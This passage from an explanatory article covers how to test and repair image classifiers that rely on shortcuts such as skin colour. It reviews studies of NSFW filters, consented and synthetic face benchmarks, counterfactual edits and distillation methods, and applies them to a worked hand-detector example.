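|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | Real | 0.698 | 0.603 |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Q16 | Real | 0.584 | 0.609 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.499 | 0.726 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the classifiers cover different kinds of unsafe content. MultiHeaded, trained only on generated images, was much worse on real ones. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, trained on real photographs, were worse on generated images, but Q16, also trained on real photographs, was not. The real and generated collections also differ in content, and the annotators agreed only moderately on what was unsafe.

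Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the misclassified generated images looked like paintings or were grids of several small images. To test these features separately, they made 153 variations of 17 real images that the classifiers had recognised as unsafe, using either an oil-painting style or a grid. The classifiers generally recognised fewer of the variations as unsafe as the style grew stronger or the grid finer. A test set therefore needs to match the kinds of image the model will receive, including generated ones if users can upload them.

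### A consented benchmark for people

Collecting photographs of many different people is expensive, and many public datasets use photographs copied from the web without consent. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, present FHIBE, an alternative from Sony AI with 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants agreed to this use of their images, were paid and can withdraw the images at any time.

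The annotations cover age, pronouns, ancestry, hair, pose, lighting, weather, scene and camera. They also mark 33 points on the body and outline 28 kinds of region, such as an arm or jewellery. Participants reported their own skin tone as one of six Fitzpatrick types, so the label doesn't depend on someone else guessing it from a dim picture.

Xiang and colleagues used the dataset to test models for eight tasks, including finding people and faces. The groups with the best results more often included people who were younger, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry, while those with the worst results more often included people who were older, had darker skin or had African ancestry. The pattern varied between models, even for the same task.

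Person detectors were more accurate on people with darker skin in FHIBE, but on people with lighter skin in FACET, an older dataset. For one detector, the number of visible body points helped explain its errors. Among images where many points were visible, Xiang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between skin tones. Pose and occlusion may have caused much of the apparent effect of skin tone, so such differences need further investigation.

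They also found a likely shortcut in CLIP. Covering the person made CLIP better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at recognising outdoor ones, which suggests that it treated a person as a sign that the scene was outdoors. The effect was especially strong for people of African ancestry.

Even this dataset has few images per group when it is divided by age group, pronouns, ancestry subregion and skin tone together. The resulting 1,234 groups have a median of nine images. If a model is right on eight of nine, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from about 57% to 98%. When Xiang and colleagues compared the best and worst groups, they used only groups with at least ten people and corrected for the number of comparisons.

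FHIBE could supply part of a hand detector's test set, but not the images without people. Its subjects tend to be close to the camera and near the centre, which may be why many models scored better on it than on web photographs. The team used a diffusion model to paint over bystanders and personal details, so some of the photographs contain generated patches. They checked that this didn't make the images less useful for evaluation, but the patches could matter to a developer looking for origin cues.

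Such datasets are rare because they are expensive. The team paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept 10,318, or about $30 per usable image. Fixed costs added around $450,000. At $30 per image, a hand detector's test set with six groups of 400 images would cost about $72,000 before fixed costs, although it would need far fewer annotations.

### Whether synthetic images can be the test

Developers would avoid much of this expense if synthetic test images gave the same results as real ones. In 2021, Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel reported in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* that testing face recognition systems on GAN-generated faces often gave error rates and rankings similar to those from real faces. Five years later, a broader comparison ranked their dataset, SynMulti-PIE, near the bottom.

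Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, tested 24 face recognition models on 12 synthetic datasets and seven real ones. The models had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person. To compare the rankings from two datasets, the researchers used Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. These are averages over four measures of error and the seven real datasets:

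| Synthetic dataset | Mean ρ |
|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.87 |
| Vec2Face | 0.87 |
| DCFace | 0.77 |
| CemiFace | 0.65 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.52 |

MorphFace and Vec2Face disagreed with the real datasets no more than the real datasets disagreed with one another. SynMulti-PIE and ControlFace10k did worst, although both were designed for testing. In ControlFace10k, different people looked too similar. In SynMulti-PIE, some pairs of pictures of the same person differed so much that no reasonable model could match them, while other pairs were too easy.

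A dataset more similar to real images was not always a better test. CemiFace was closer to the real datasets than MorphFace by the Fréchet inception distance, but gave a less accurate ranking of the models.

Even the two best datasets did not reproduce the error rates measured on real images. Accuracy on them differed from accuracy on real images by about three percentage points on average. When the researchers allowed one false match in 1,000 comparisons of different people, the share of true matches that a model rejected differed by 11 to 12 points. When they allowed no false matches, that share differed by 24 points. A company could use these datasets to shortlist models, but not to promise a customer a particular error rate.

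A correct ranking of 24 very different models also doesn't ensure the right choice between two good ones. Suppose two models score 90% and 89% on real images, and 89% and 90% on synthetic ones. Each score shifts by only one point, but the synthetic test picks the wrong model. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026), a protocol for drone images, therefore does not accept a small shift alone as proof that two benchmarks are equivalent. It fixes the model, image preparation and scoring before the comparison, and forbids tuning a model for the synthetic test. It also counts unreadable answers as empty predictions instead of leaving them out.

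A synthetic benchmark may miss shortcuts learned from synthetic training images, even if it ranks other models well. Most of the models that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested had learned from photographs. If a hand detector has learned a cue from one generator, test images from that generator may contain the same cue, so the detector can still rely on it. Synthetic images are more useful for tests that change one cue at a time. Someone still needs real images to establish that a synthetic benchmark works, although others can then reuse it for the same task.

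Developers can also combine the two kinds of test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a method that runs some trials both in simulation and on the real robot, then uses the differences to correct a large number of simulated trials. For images, the estimate would be

corrected accuracy = accuracy on all synthetic images + average of (real − synthetic) over the pairs.

Suppose a model scores 98% on 10,000 synthetic images. It scores 88% on 200 photographs and 97% on synthetic versions of the same scenes, a gap of 9 percentage points. Subtracting that gap from 98% gives a corrected accuracy of 89%. In the robot study, the method needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials for an equally precise estimate. The reduction is modest because pairs are still needed to measure the difference between simulation and reality.

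### Monitoring after release

A model can pass a good test and start failing months later because its inputs have changed. According to Biometric Update's *Synthetic face datasets show potential for biometrics benchmarking*, tests for deployment must still cover the intended users, cameras, environments, demographic groups and security conditions. All of these can change after release.

The developer of a hand detector should watch for new cameras or software updates that alter colour and compression, and for different lamps, seasons, rooms and materials. New customers may bring other skin tones, and a workplace may switch from blue gloves to brown ones. A platform may begin to receive filtered or generated pictures. The developer can log each image's brightness, sharpness, size and device type and compare them with the test set. A change in these values doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen,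 but it shows when to label new images.

The share of images in which the model reports a hand is also worth logging, but errors can cancel out. If the model misses 100 more gloved hands and mistakes 100 more wooden tools for hands, the share stays the same.

People therefore have to label a random sample of recent images, including those where the model found nothing. In the constructed example from the first section, the colour rule answered "no hand" 1,250 times and was wrong in 500 of those cases. A sample of 50 such answers would contain about 20 missed hands, while checking only the alarms would reveal none. If hands rarely appear in use, a random sample will contain few misses, so the developer should also label extra images from new cameras, rooms and customers.

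When a new kind of glove causes errors, the developer should photograph it on hands and lying empty on the bench, and add both kinds of photo to the test set as separate groups. Otherwise the next version of the model could pass the test by treating the glove itself as a hand.

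## Finding out whether a model uses skin colour, and repairing it

Suppose the hand detector misses 25% of the dark-skinned hands in its test set of real images but only 8% of the light-skinned ones. The developer can't tell why from these error rates alone. The detector may use skin colour to recognise hands, or the dark-skinned hands may have poorer contrast or be in harder poses, and each cause needs a different repair.

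### Changing only the skin colour

A counterfactual pair can separate these explanations because its two images differ only in skin colour. A developer with a rendering script can make a pair by rendering the same scene twice with different skin materials. With a photograph, someone has to edit the skin. The developer then runs the model on both versions of each image in a set and counts how often its answer changes. The set should include images that the model gets wrong. If it contains only hands that the model found, every changed answer will be a newly missed hand, even if the edit only adds a little noise.

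Editing the skin colour must leave the pose, outline, shadows and background unchanged. Comparing the pixels outside the hand before and after the edit catches some mistakes, and people who don't know the model's answers can look for others. The developer should also run images through the same editing program without changing the colour. If the model's answers still change, traces left by the program caused it.

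Contrast is harder to hold fixed. Darkening a hand makes it stand out more against a pale wall and less against a dark one, so the developer should test both. These are constructed results for 200 photographs per row:

| Edit | "Hand" became "no hand" | "No hand" became "hand" | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin darkened, pale background | 54 | 2 | 28% |
| Light skin darkened, dark background | 62 | 2 | 32% |
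| Hand edited, colour unchanged | 5 | 3 | 4% |
| Grey tool recoloured like skin | 0 | 46 | 23% |

Editing alone changes 4% of the answers, so the new colour accounts for roughly 24 to 28 percentage points. The loss is nearly as large on pale backgrounds, where the darkened hands stand out better than before, so contrast can't be the main cause. In the last row, the model makes the opposite error and mistakes a tool for a hand because of the tool's colour.

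Such an effect may not show up in accuracy alone. If the model stopped detecting 30 hands after the edit and started detecting 30 others, its accuracy would stay the same even though 60 answers had changed. The scores behind the answers are also worth recording. In the two-feature model from the first section, training with 25% conflicting images left a colour weight of 0.27. Reversing a hand's colour then lowers its score by 4 × 0.27, or about 1.1. That may not be enough to change the answer, but it could be on a half-hidden hand, where shape contributes less to the score.

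### Face photographs with altered skin

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM (2018) ran this kind of test on the company's own commercial service, which classifies faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that three such services were much less accurate on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. The IBM researchers used 1,204 portraits of members of parliament from African and European countries. The service correctly classified 82.5% of the dark-skinned women, 98.5% of the light-skinned women and more than 99% of both dark-skinned and light-skinned men.

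The researchers split each image into brightness and two colour values. In these evenly lit portraits, light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness. Their first method added a constant to the brightness. As written, the formula changes the whole picture, including the background. The second method, optimal transport, gave the skin the range of brightness typical of a lighter or darker person while changing the image as little as possible. Its results looked more realistic than the first method's.

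Lightening or darkening the women's skin changed few of the service's classifications. Of 212 dark-skinned women, the service classified 5 correctly only after the first method lightened their skin, and 9 only after the second method did. Of 296 light-skinned women, it misclassified none after the first method darkened their skin, and 2 after the second method did.

Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect on the service's answers. Skin type can't explain most of the 16-point gap between the two groups of women, since 9 of 212 is only about 4 percentage points. But it does have a small effect. The researchers counted only 33 misclassified dark-skinned women in all, so lightening the skin corrected up to about a quarter of the errors. The average change in score after the more realistic edit was also significantly different from zero for these women.

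The researchers then noticed that 29 of the 33 had short hair. These are the service's accuracies on women by hair length:

| | Dark skin | Light skin |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Hair length seems to matter for both groups, but a gap between them remains in each row. The researchers also cropped the hair out of the pictures and trained new classifiers on the crops. Accuracy was still lowest for dark-skinned women, for example 66% compared with 81% for light-skinned women. The researchers took this as evidence that hair did not cause the gap either. The result shows that such a gap can arise without hair, but not that IBM's service ignored hair, because the experiment used different classifiers.

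In a third experiment, the researchers trained a network they could inspect and looked for the smallest parts of a face that still led it to classify the face as female. Lips, eyes and cheeks stood out, often with visible make-up. The training photographs showed celebrities, who tend to wear more make-up than most people.

### Why group error rates can mislead

Comparing error rates between skin-colour groups can suggest that a classifier uses skin colour when another feature causes the difference. Suppose a classifier does not use skin colour and misclassifies 30% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women. In the parliament portraits, 72% of the dark-skinned women and 46% of the light-skinned women had short hair. The classifier would therefore misclassify 23% of the dark-skinned women and 16.5% of the light-skinned women.

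*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used synthetic faces to avoid this problem. The faces were generated in matched sets, called transects, with attributes such as gender, skin tone and hair length controlled separately. The usual comparison between groups indicated that gender classifiers were biased by gender and skin colour. The matched faces instead indicated biases due to gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

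Both studies found that skin colour explained less than group error rates had suggested. They seem to disagree about hair, but the cropping experiment is weaker evidence because it did not vary the hair shown to a given classifier. Matched faces are also imperfect evidence, because a generator may change several things at once, as FLUX.1-dev did with braids and skin tone.

The error rates are still a problem for the people affected, because dark-skinned women are misclassified equally often whichever feature causes the errors. But the cause matters for the repair, because adding dark-skinned women with long hair to the training data would do little for a classifier that fails on women with short hair. The two studies also provide little evidence about a hand detector trained on renders with a single skin tone, where colour may be the easiest cue.

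### Searching for images that fail

A developer who has no suspect yet can let a program search for failures. In *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (2019), McDuff, Song and colleagues trained a GAN to generate faces of a chosen gender and one of four racial groups. They then searched it for faces on which commercial services failed. The search gives each candidate face the value

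(1 − α) × failure + α × distance from the nearest face already found.

Failure is 1 if the service gets the face wrong and 0 otherwise. The second term is higher for faces that differ from earlier finds, so the search doesn't keep returning to one kind of face. The program predicts this value for faces it hasn't tried, generates a promising one, and updates its predictions with the result. With 400 images, the search found almost 50% more failures than random sampling, and α = 0.6 worked best. *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018) had reported a similar gain, over 40%, when searching six settings of a face simulator.

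IBM's face detector missed 16.9% of the generated Black faces, 7.6% of the South Asian ones and 4.0% of the Northeast Asian ones. The missed faces were also darker on average than the detected ones. McDuff and colleagues took this to suggest that skin tone is a key variable. This is plausible, but the generator changed facial features along with skin, so these faces can't isolate the effect of colour. IBM's gender classifier did worst on Northeast Asian faces, misclassifying 20% of them, which skin tone alone would not explain.

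The generator can also make mistakes that look like the classifier's. Five raters checked 400 generated faces, and in seven of the faces (1.75%) the majority saw a different gender from the one requested. That rate is large compared with the 2.84% gender error measured for a second company, SightEngine. The raters were not asked to check race.

For a hand detector, the program could search the settings of the rendering script, such as skin material, glove colour and lamp. It looks for unusually hard images, so the detector's error rate on them doesn't apply to ordinary use. If most of them show brown gloves, the developer can test the effect of glove colour with counterfactual pairs.

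### False alarms in three image filters

Skin colour and bare skin are easy to confuse in filters for "not safe for work" (NSFW) content, which are meant to detect sexual or otherwise offensive images. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three of them on pictures of people that should all have passed. These are the shares of images from a large web collection that the filters wrongly flagged:

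| Filter | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

All three flagged women more often than men, and people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. In many of the pictures, the women were eating, playing sports or posing for the camera. CLIP-classifier flagged 834 of the 11,106 pictures in the collection, but only one of 11,685 pictures without people.

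The difference by skin tone is less certain. The collection had 8,607 images of people with lighter skin and 1,048 of people with darker skin, so the 0.1% in the first row is a single image. The comparison also didn't hold gender fixed. If CLIP-classifier responded only to gender, at the rates in the table, women would have to make up about 43% of the lighter-skin images and 7% of the darker-skin ones to produce the measured gap. Gender alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but clothing, age and setting may also differ between the two groups. Recolouring the skin in the same pictures would separate the effect of skin colour from the effects of these other differences.

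Leu and colleagues instead used saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the answer. They made the maps for two of the filters by covering random regions and measuring how the score changed. The maps often highlighted women's faces. In one picture, CLIP-classifier responded to a woman's face although a man with far more bare skin stood next to her. CLIP-distance responded to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts.

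The maps left other questions open. NSFW-CNN often flagged people who were eating, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it reacted to open mouths or to close-ups of faces. It also flagged hands, perhaps because they show bare skin. A map can highlight a hand without showing whether the filter used its colour, shape or texture.

Saliency maps are easy to misread for a hand detector. If the detector relies on skin colour, the map will highlight the hand, which is what the developer hopes to see. A map is more useful when the cue lies outside the hand, such as a watermark in a corner, though someone still has to recognise the cue. If the cue is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, there is no particular region for the map to highlight.

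### When the cue is hard to edit

If a suspected cue is difficult to add or remove convincingly, the developer can split the real test images by that cue. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) did this in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* for networks that detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a drain, a tube visible in the X-ray, so a network can learn to recognise treated patients instead of the condition.

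The researchers compared the same 300 X-rays of people without a collapsed lung with X-rays of different groups of patients who had one. After training on 24,000 images, the networks had an AUC of 0.85 when all of these patients had drains and 0.77 when none did. On X-rays from another source, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.66. The first gap had been 10 points with 4,000 training images, so six times as much data reduced it by only 2 points.

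This agrees with the suspicion that the networks use drains, but it is a group comparison, and patients with and without drains may also differ in how severe their condition is. The method is still cheap. Two students without experience in medical imaging labelled the drains in one of the two datasets.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Other tools examine the network's internal features. Checking whether skin tone can be read from these features isn't enough, because a network may hold information that it doesn't use. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, therefore varied how much information about an attribute a network held and measured whether its errors varied too.

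They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays and gave each one a second output that predicted the patient's age from the same internal features. During training, they multiplied the age output's influence on those features by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushed the network to encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushed it to remove age. They trained five networks with each of 25 factors, for a total of 125. For each network, they measured how accurately age could be predicted from the features and how much the error rates varied with age.

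If networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode it more strongly should treat age groups less equally. The rank correlation between age encoding and unequal treatment was 0.22 on the original images. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers removed images so that patients with fluid were about 11 years older on average than those without. When they balanced the ages, no significant correlation remained.

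How strongly a network encoded age was by itself a poor guide to whether it used age. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced images and 47% after training on the skewed ones.

The method can also provide evidence against a shortcut. In the data for a skin-condition model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest. The model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but weakening the encoding of age did not significantly change this inequality. The correlation between the two was 0.18 (p = 0.07), not far below the 0.22 taken as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays, so a weak shortcut remains possible.

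For a hand detector, the second output would predict skin tone. The developer would need skin-tone labels and enough computing time to train many versions. Brown and colleagues measured unequal performance between groups, so a detector that mistakes wood for hands would pass their test if it found hands of all skin tones equally well.

### Separating a used cue from a correlated one

Researchers often check what a network encodes with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept, such as skin tone, from the activations of one layer. If concepts are correlated in the images used for the check, the probe can predict a concept that the layer doesn't encode. For example, if 90% of the hands in those images are dark and 90% of the other objects are light, a probe can predict tone with 90% accuracy from features that encode only whether there is a hand.

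Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, address this by examining all recorded concepts together with the correct label. Their method first finds the combination of concepts and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly. It subtracts these and repeats the search until a new pair adds little. It then divides the variance explained by each pair among the concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each further concept gets credit only for what the earlier ones left unexplained. For every layer,

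shares of all concepts + share of the label + unexplained share = 1.

The researchers tested the method on skin-lesion photographs by adding an artificial microscope frame to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma training images. As the networks came to rely on the frame, the frame's share of the total importance across all concepts and classes in the final layer rose from about 0% to 43%.

They also examined a network that couldn't have learned this cue because none of its training images contained the frame. They used test images in which the frame was increasingly common among melanomas. ICON gave the frame less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while a probe gave it up to 12%. ICON also gave less than 1% to a timestamp that often appeared with the frame but was absent from all training images.

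On brain scans, where it was not known beforehand which features the network used, the method suggested that a network trained to recognise binge drinkers relied mainly on the person's sex. The network was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers retrained it on a subset in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller training set may explain some of that drop, but the result still supports the idea that the network had relied on sex.

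Rane and colleagues recommend checking any cue the method finds with a separate test, because the method only analyses correlations. It assumes that layers encode concepts linearly, and it can't identify a concept that nobody recorded, although a large share of unexplained variance is a warning that one may be missing. By convention, it assigns variance shared between concepts to the strongest one. If every hand in the test images is skin-coloured and nothing else is, colour and label match exactly, and no way of dividing the variance can show which one the network uses. To separate them, the developer again needs images of gloved hands and of skin-coloured objects.

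### Repairing the model

Once a counterfactual test has confirmed that skin colour affects the model's output, the most direct repair is to retrain the model with added counterexamples, such as darker or gloved hands and skin-coloured objects without hands. An editing program can produce these from photographs, but the developer should test the retrained model on real dark and gloved hands, because it may have adapted to that program's version of dark skin.

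Removing a correlation does not always reduce accuracy. When Brown and colleagues balanced the ages in their X-rays, AUC was 0.883, compared with 0.882 without balancing, and the networks treated age groups more equally. The binge-drinking network, however, lost most of its advantage over guessing. A model that does much worse after a repair may have learned little besides the shortcut.

Sometimes the cue is unknown, or nobody can produce images that contradict it. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, proposed a repair that uses a small, clean dataset. They train one network, the teacher, on images selected to be free of the shortcut. A second network, the student, learns from the larger flawed dataset. The student's loss is

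classification loss + sum over layers of the difference between the teacher's and the student's predictions.

The researchers attach a small classifier to each inner layer to get predictions from it. A network that uses a shortcut tends to be more confident than one trained on clean images. This extra confidence appeared in the earliest layers when the shortcut was noise spread over the whole image, and mainly in later layers when it was a small square. The second term penalises a student for differing from the teacher at any of these layers.

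They tested the method on X-rays of collapsed lungs after adding an artificial mark to all training images of one class. The disparity in the table is the difference in the share of patients found between images where the mark agrees with the label and images where it contradicts it. AUC is for images without marks:

| Mark in the training images | Disparity, ordinary training | Disparity, with teacher | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, with teacher |
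|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Square in a fixed place | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Square in a random place | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

A disparity of 1 means that the network found every patient when the mark agreed and none when it didn't. In all three cases, the student came close to the AUC of 0.75 achieved by a network trained entirely on clean images. Matching the teacher only at the final output was much less effective, with a disparity of 0.66 for the fixed square.

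The main drawback of distillation is that it needs clean data. The teacher used 20% of the original training images, or about 580 X-rays, which the ordinary networks in the table did not get in clean form. Part of the benefit may therefore come from those images rather than from the distillation. When the square was in a random place, CutMix, which pastes patches from one training image into another, reached an AUC of 0.78 without a teacher.

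A developer of a hand detector could train the teacher on a few hundred photographs in which colour doesn't predict the label, and the student on the large set of renders. The photographs have to be free of other shortcuts too. If every hand is at the centre of the picture, the student may learn from the teacher to expect hands there.

### Testing every other cue again

Repairing one shortcut can make another worse, a problem described in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). The two-feature model shows how this can happen if we add position in the picture as a third feature, with values of ±1.5, alongside colour (±2) and shape (±1). In the original renders, all three always agree with the label.

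As before, a feature's contribution grows with the square of its size. Colour contributes 4, position 2.25 and shape 1, in multiples of the shape contribution. If the developer now randomises colour, its weight stays at zero, and training divides the work between position and shape. These are the scores of three hands before and after the repair, where a positive score means "hand":

| Hand | Before | After |
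|---|---|---|
| Usual colour, centred | 7.25 | 3.25 |
| Other colour, centred | −0.75 | 3.25 |
| Usual colour, off-centre | 2.75 | −1.25 |

The repair works for colour, but the model now misses off-centre hands that it used to detect. Position's share of the score on an ordinary hand rose from 31% to 69%. Testing position before the repair would not have revealed the problem, because colour outweighed position and the model's answers would have stayed the same.

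After each repair, the developer should repeat the counterfactual test for every cue on the list, including those that seemed harmless. Randomising several cues at once is safer, and a rendering script can do it with little extra work. When Boland and colleagues trained networks on images with two artificial marks, one for each class, their method still did better than two established alternatives, one of which requires information about which images carry the marks.

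Photographs that guide several rounds of repair become validation images, so the final test set should stay unused until the last repair is finished.
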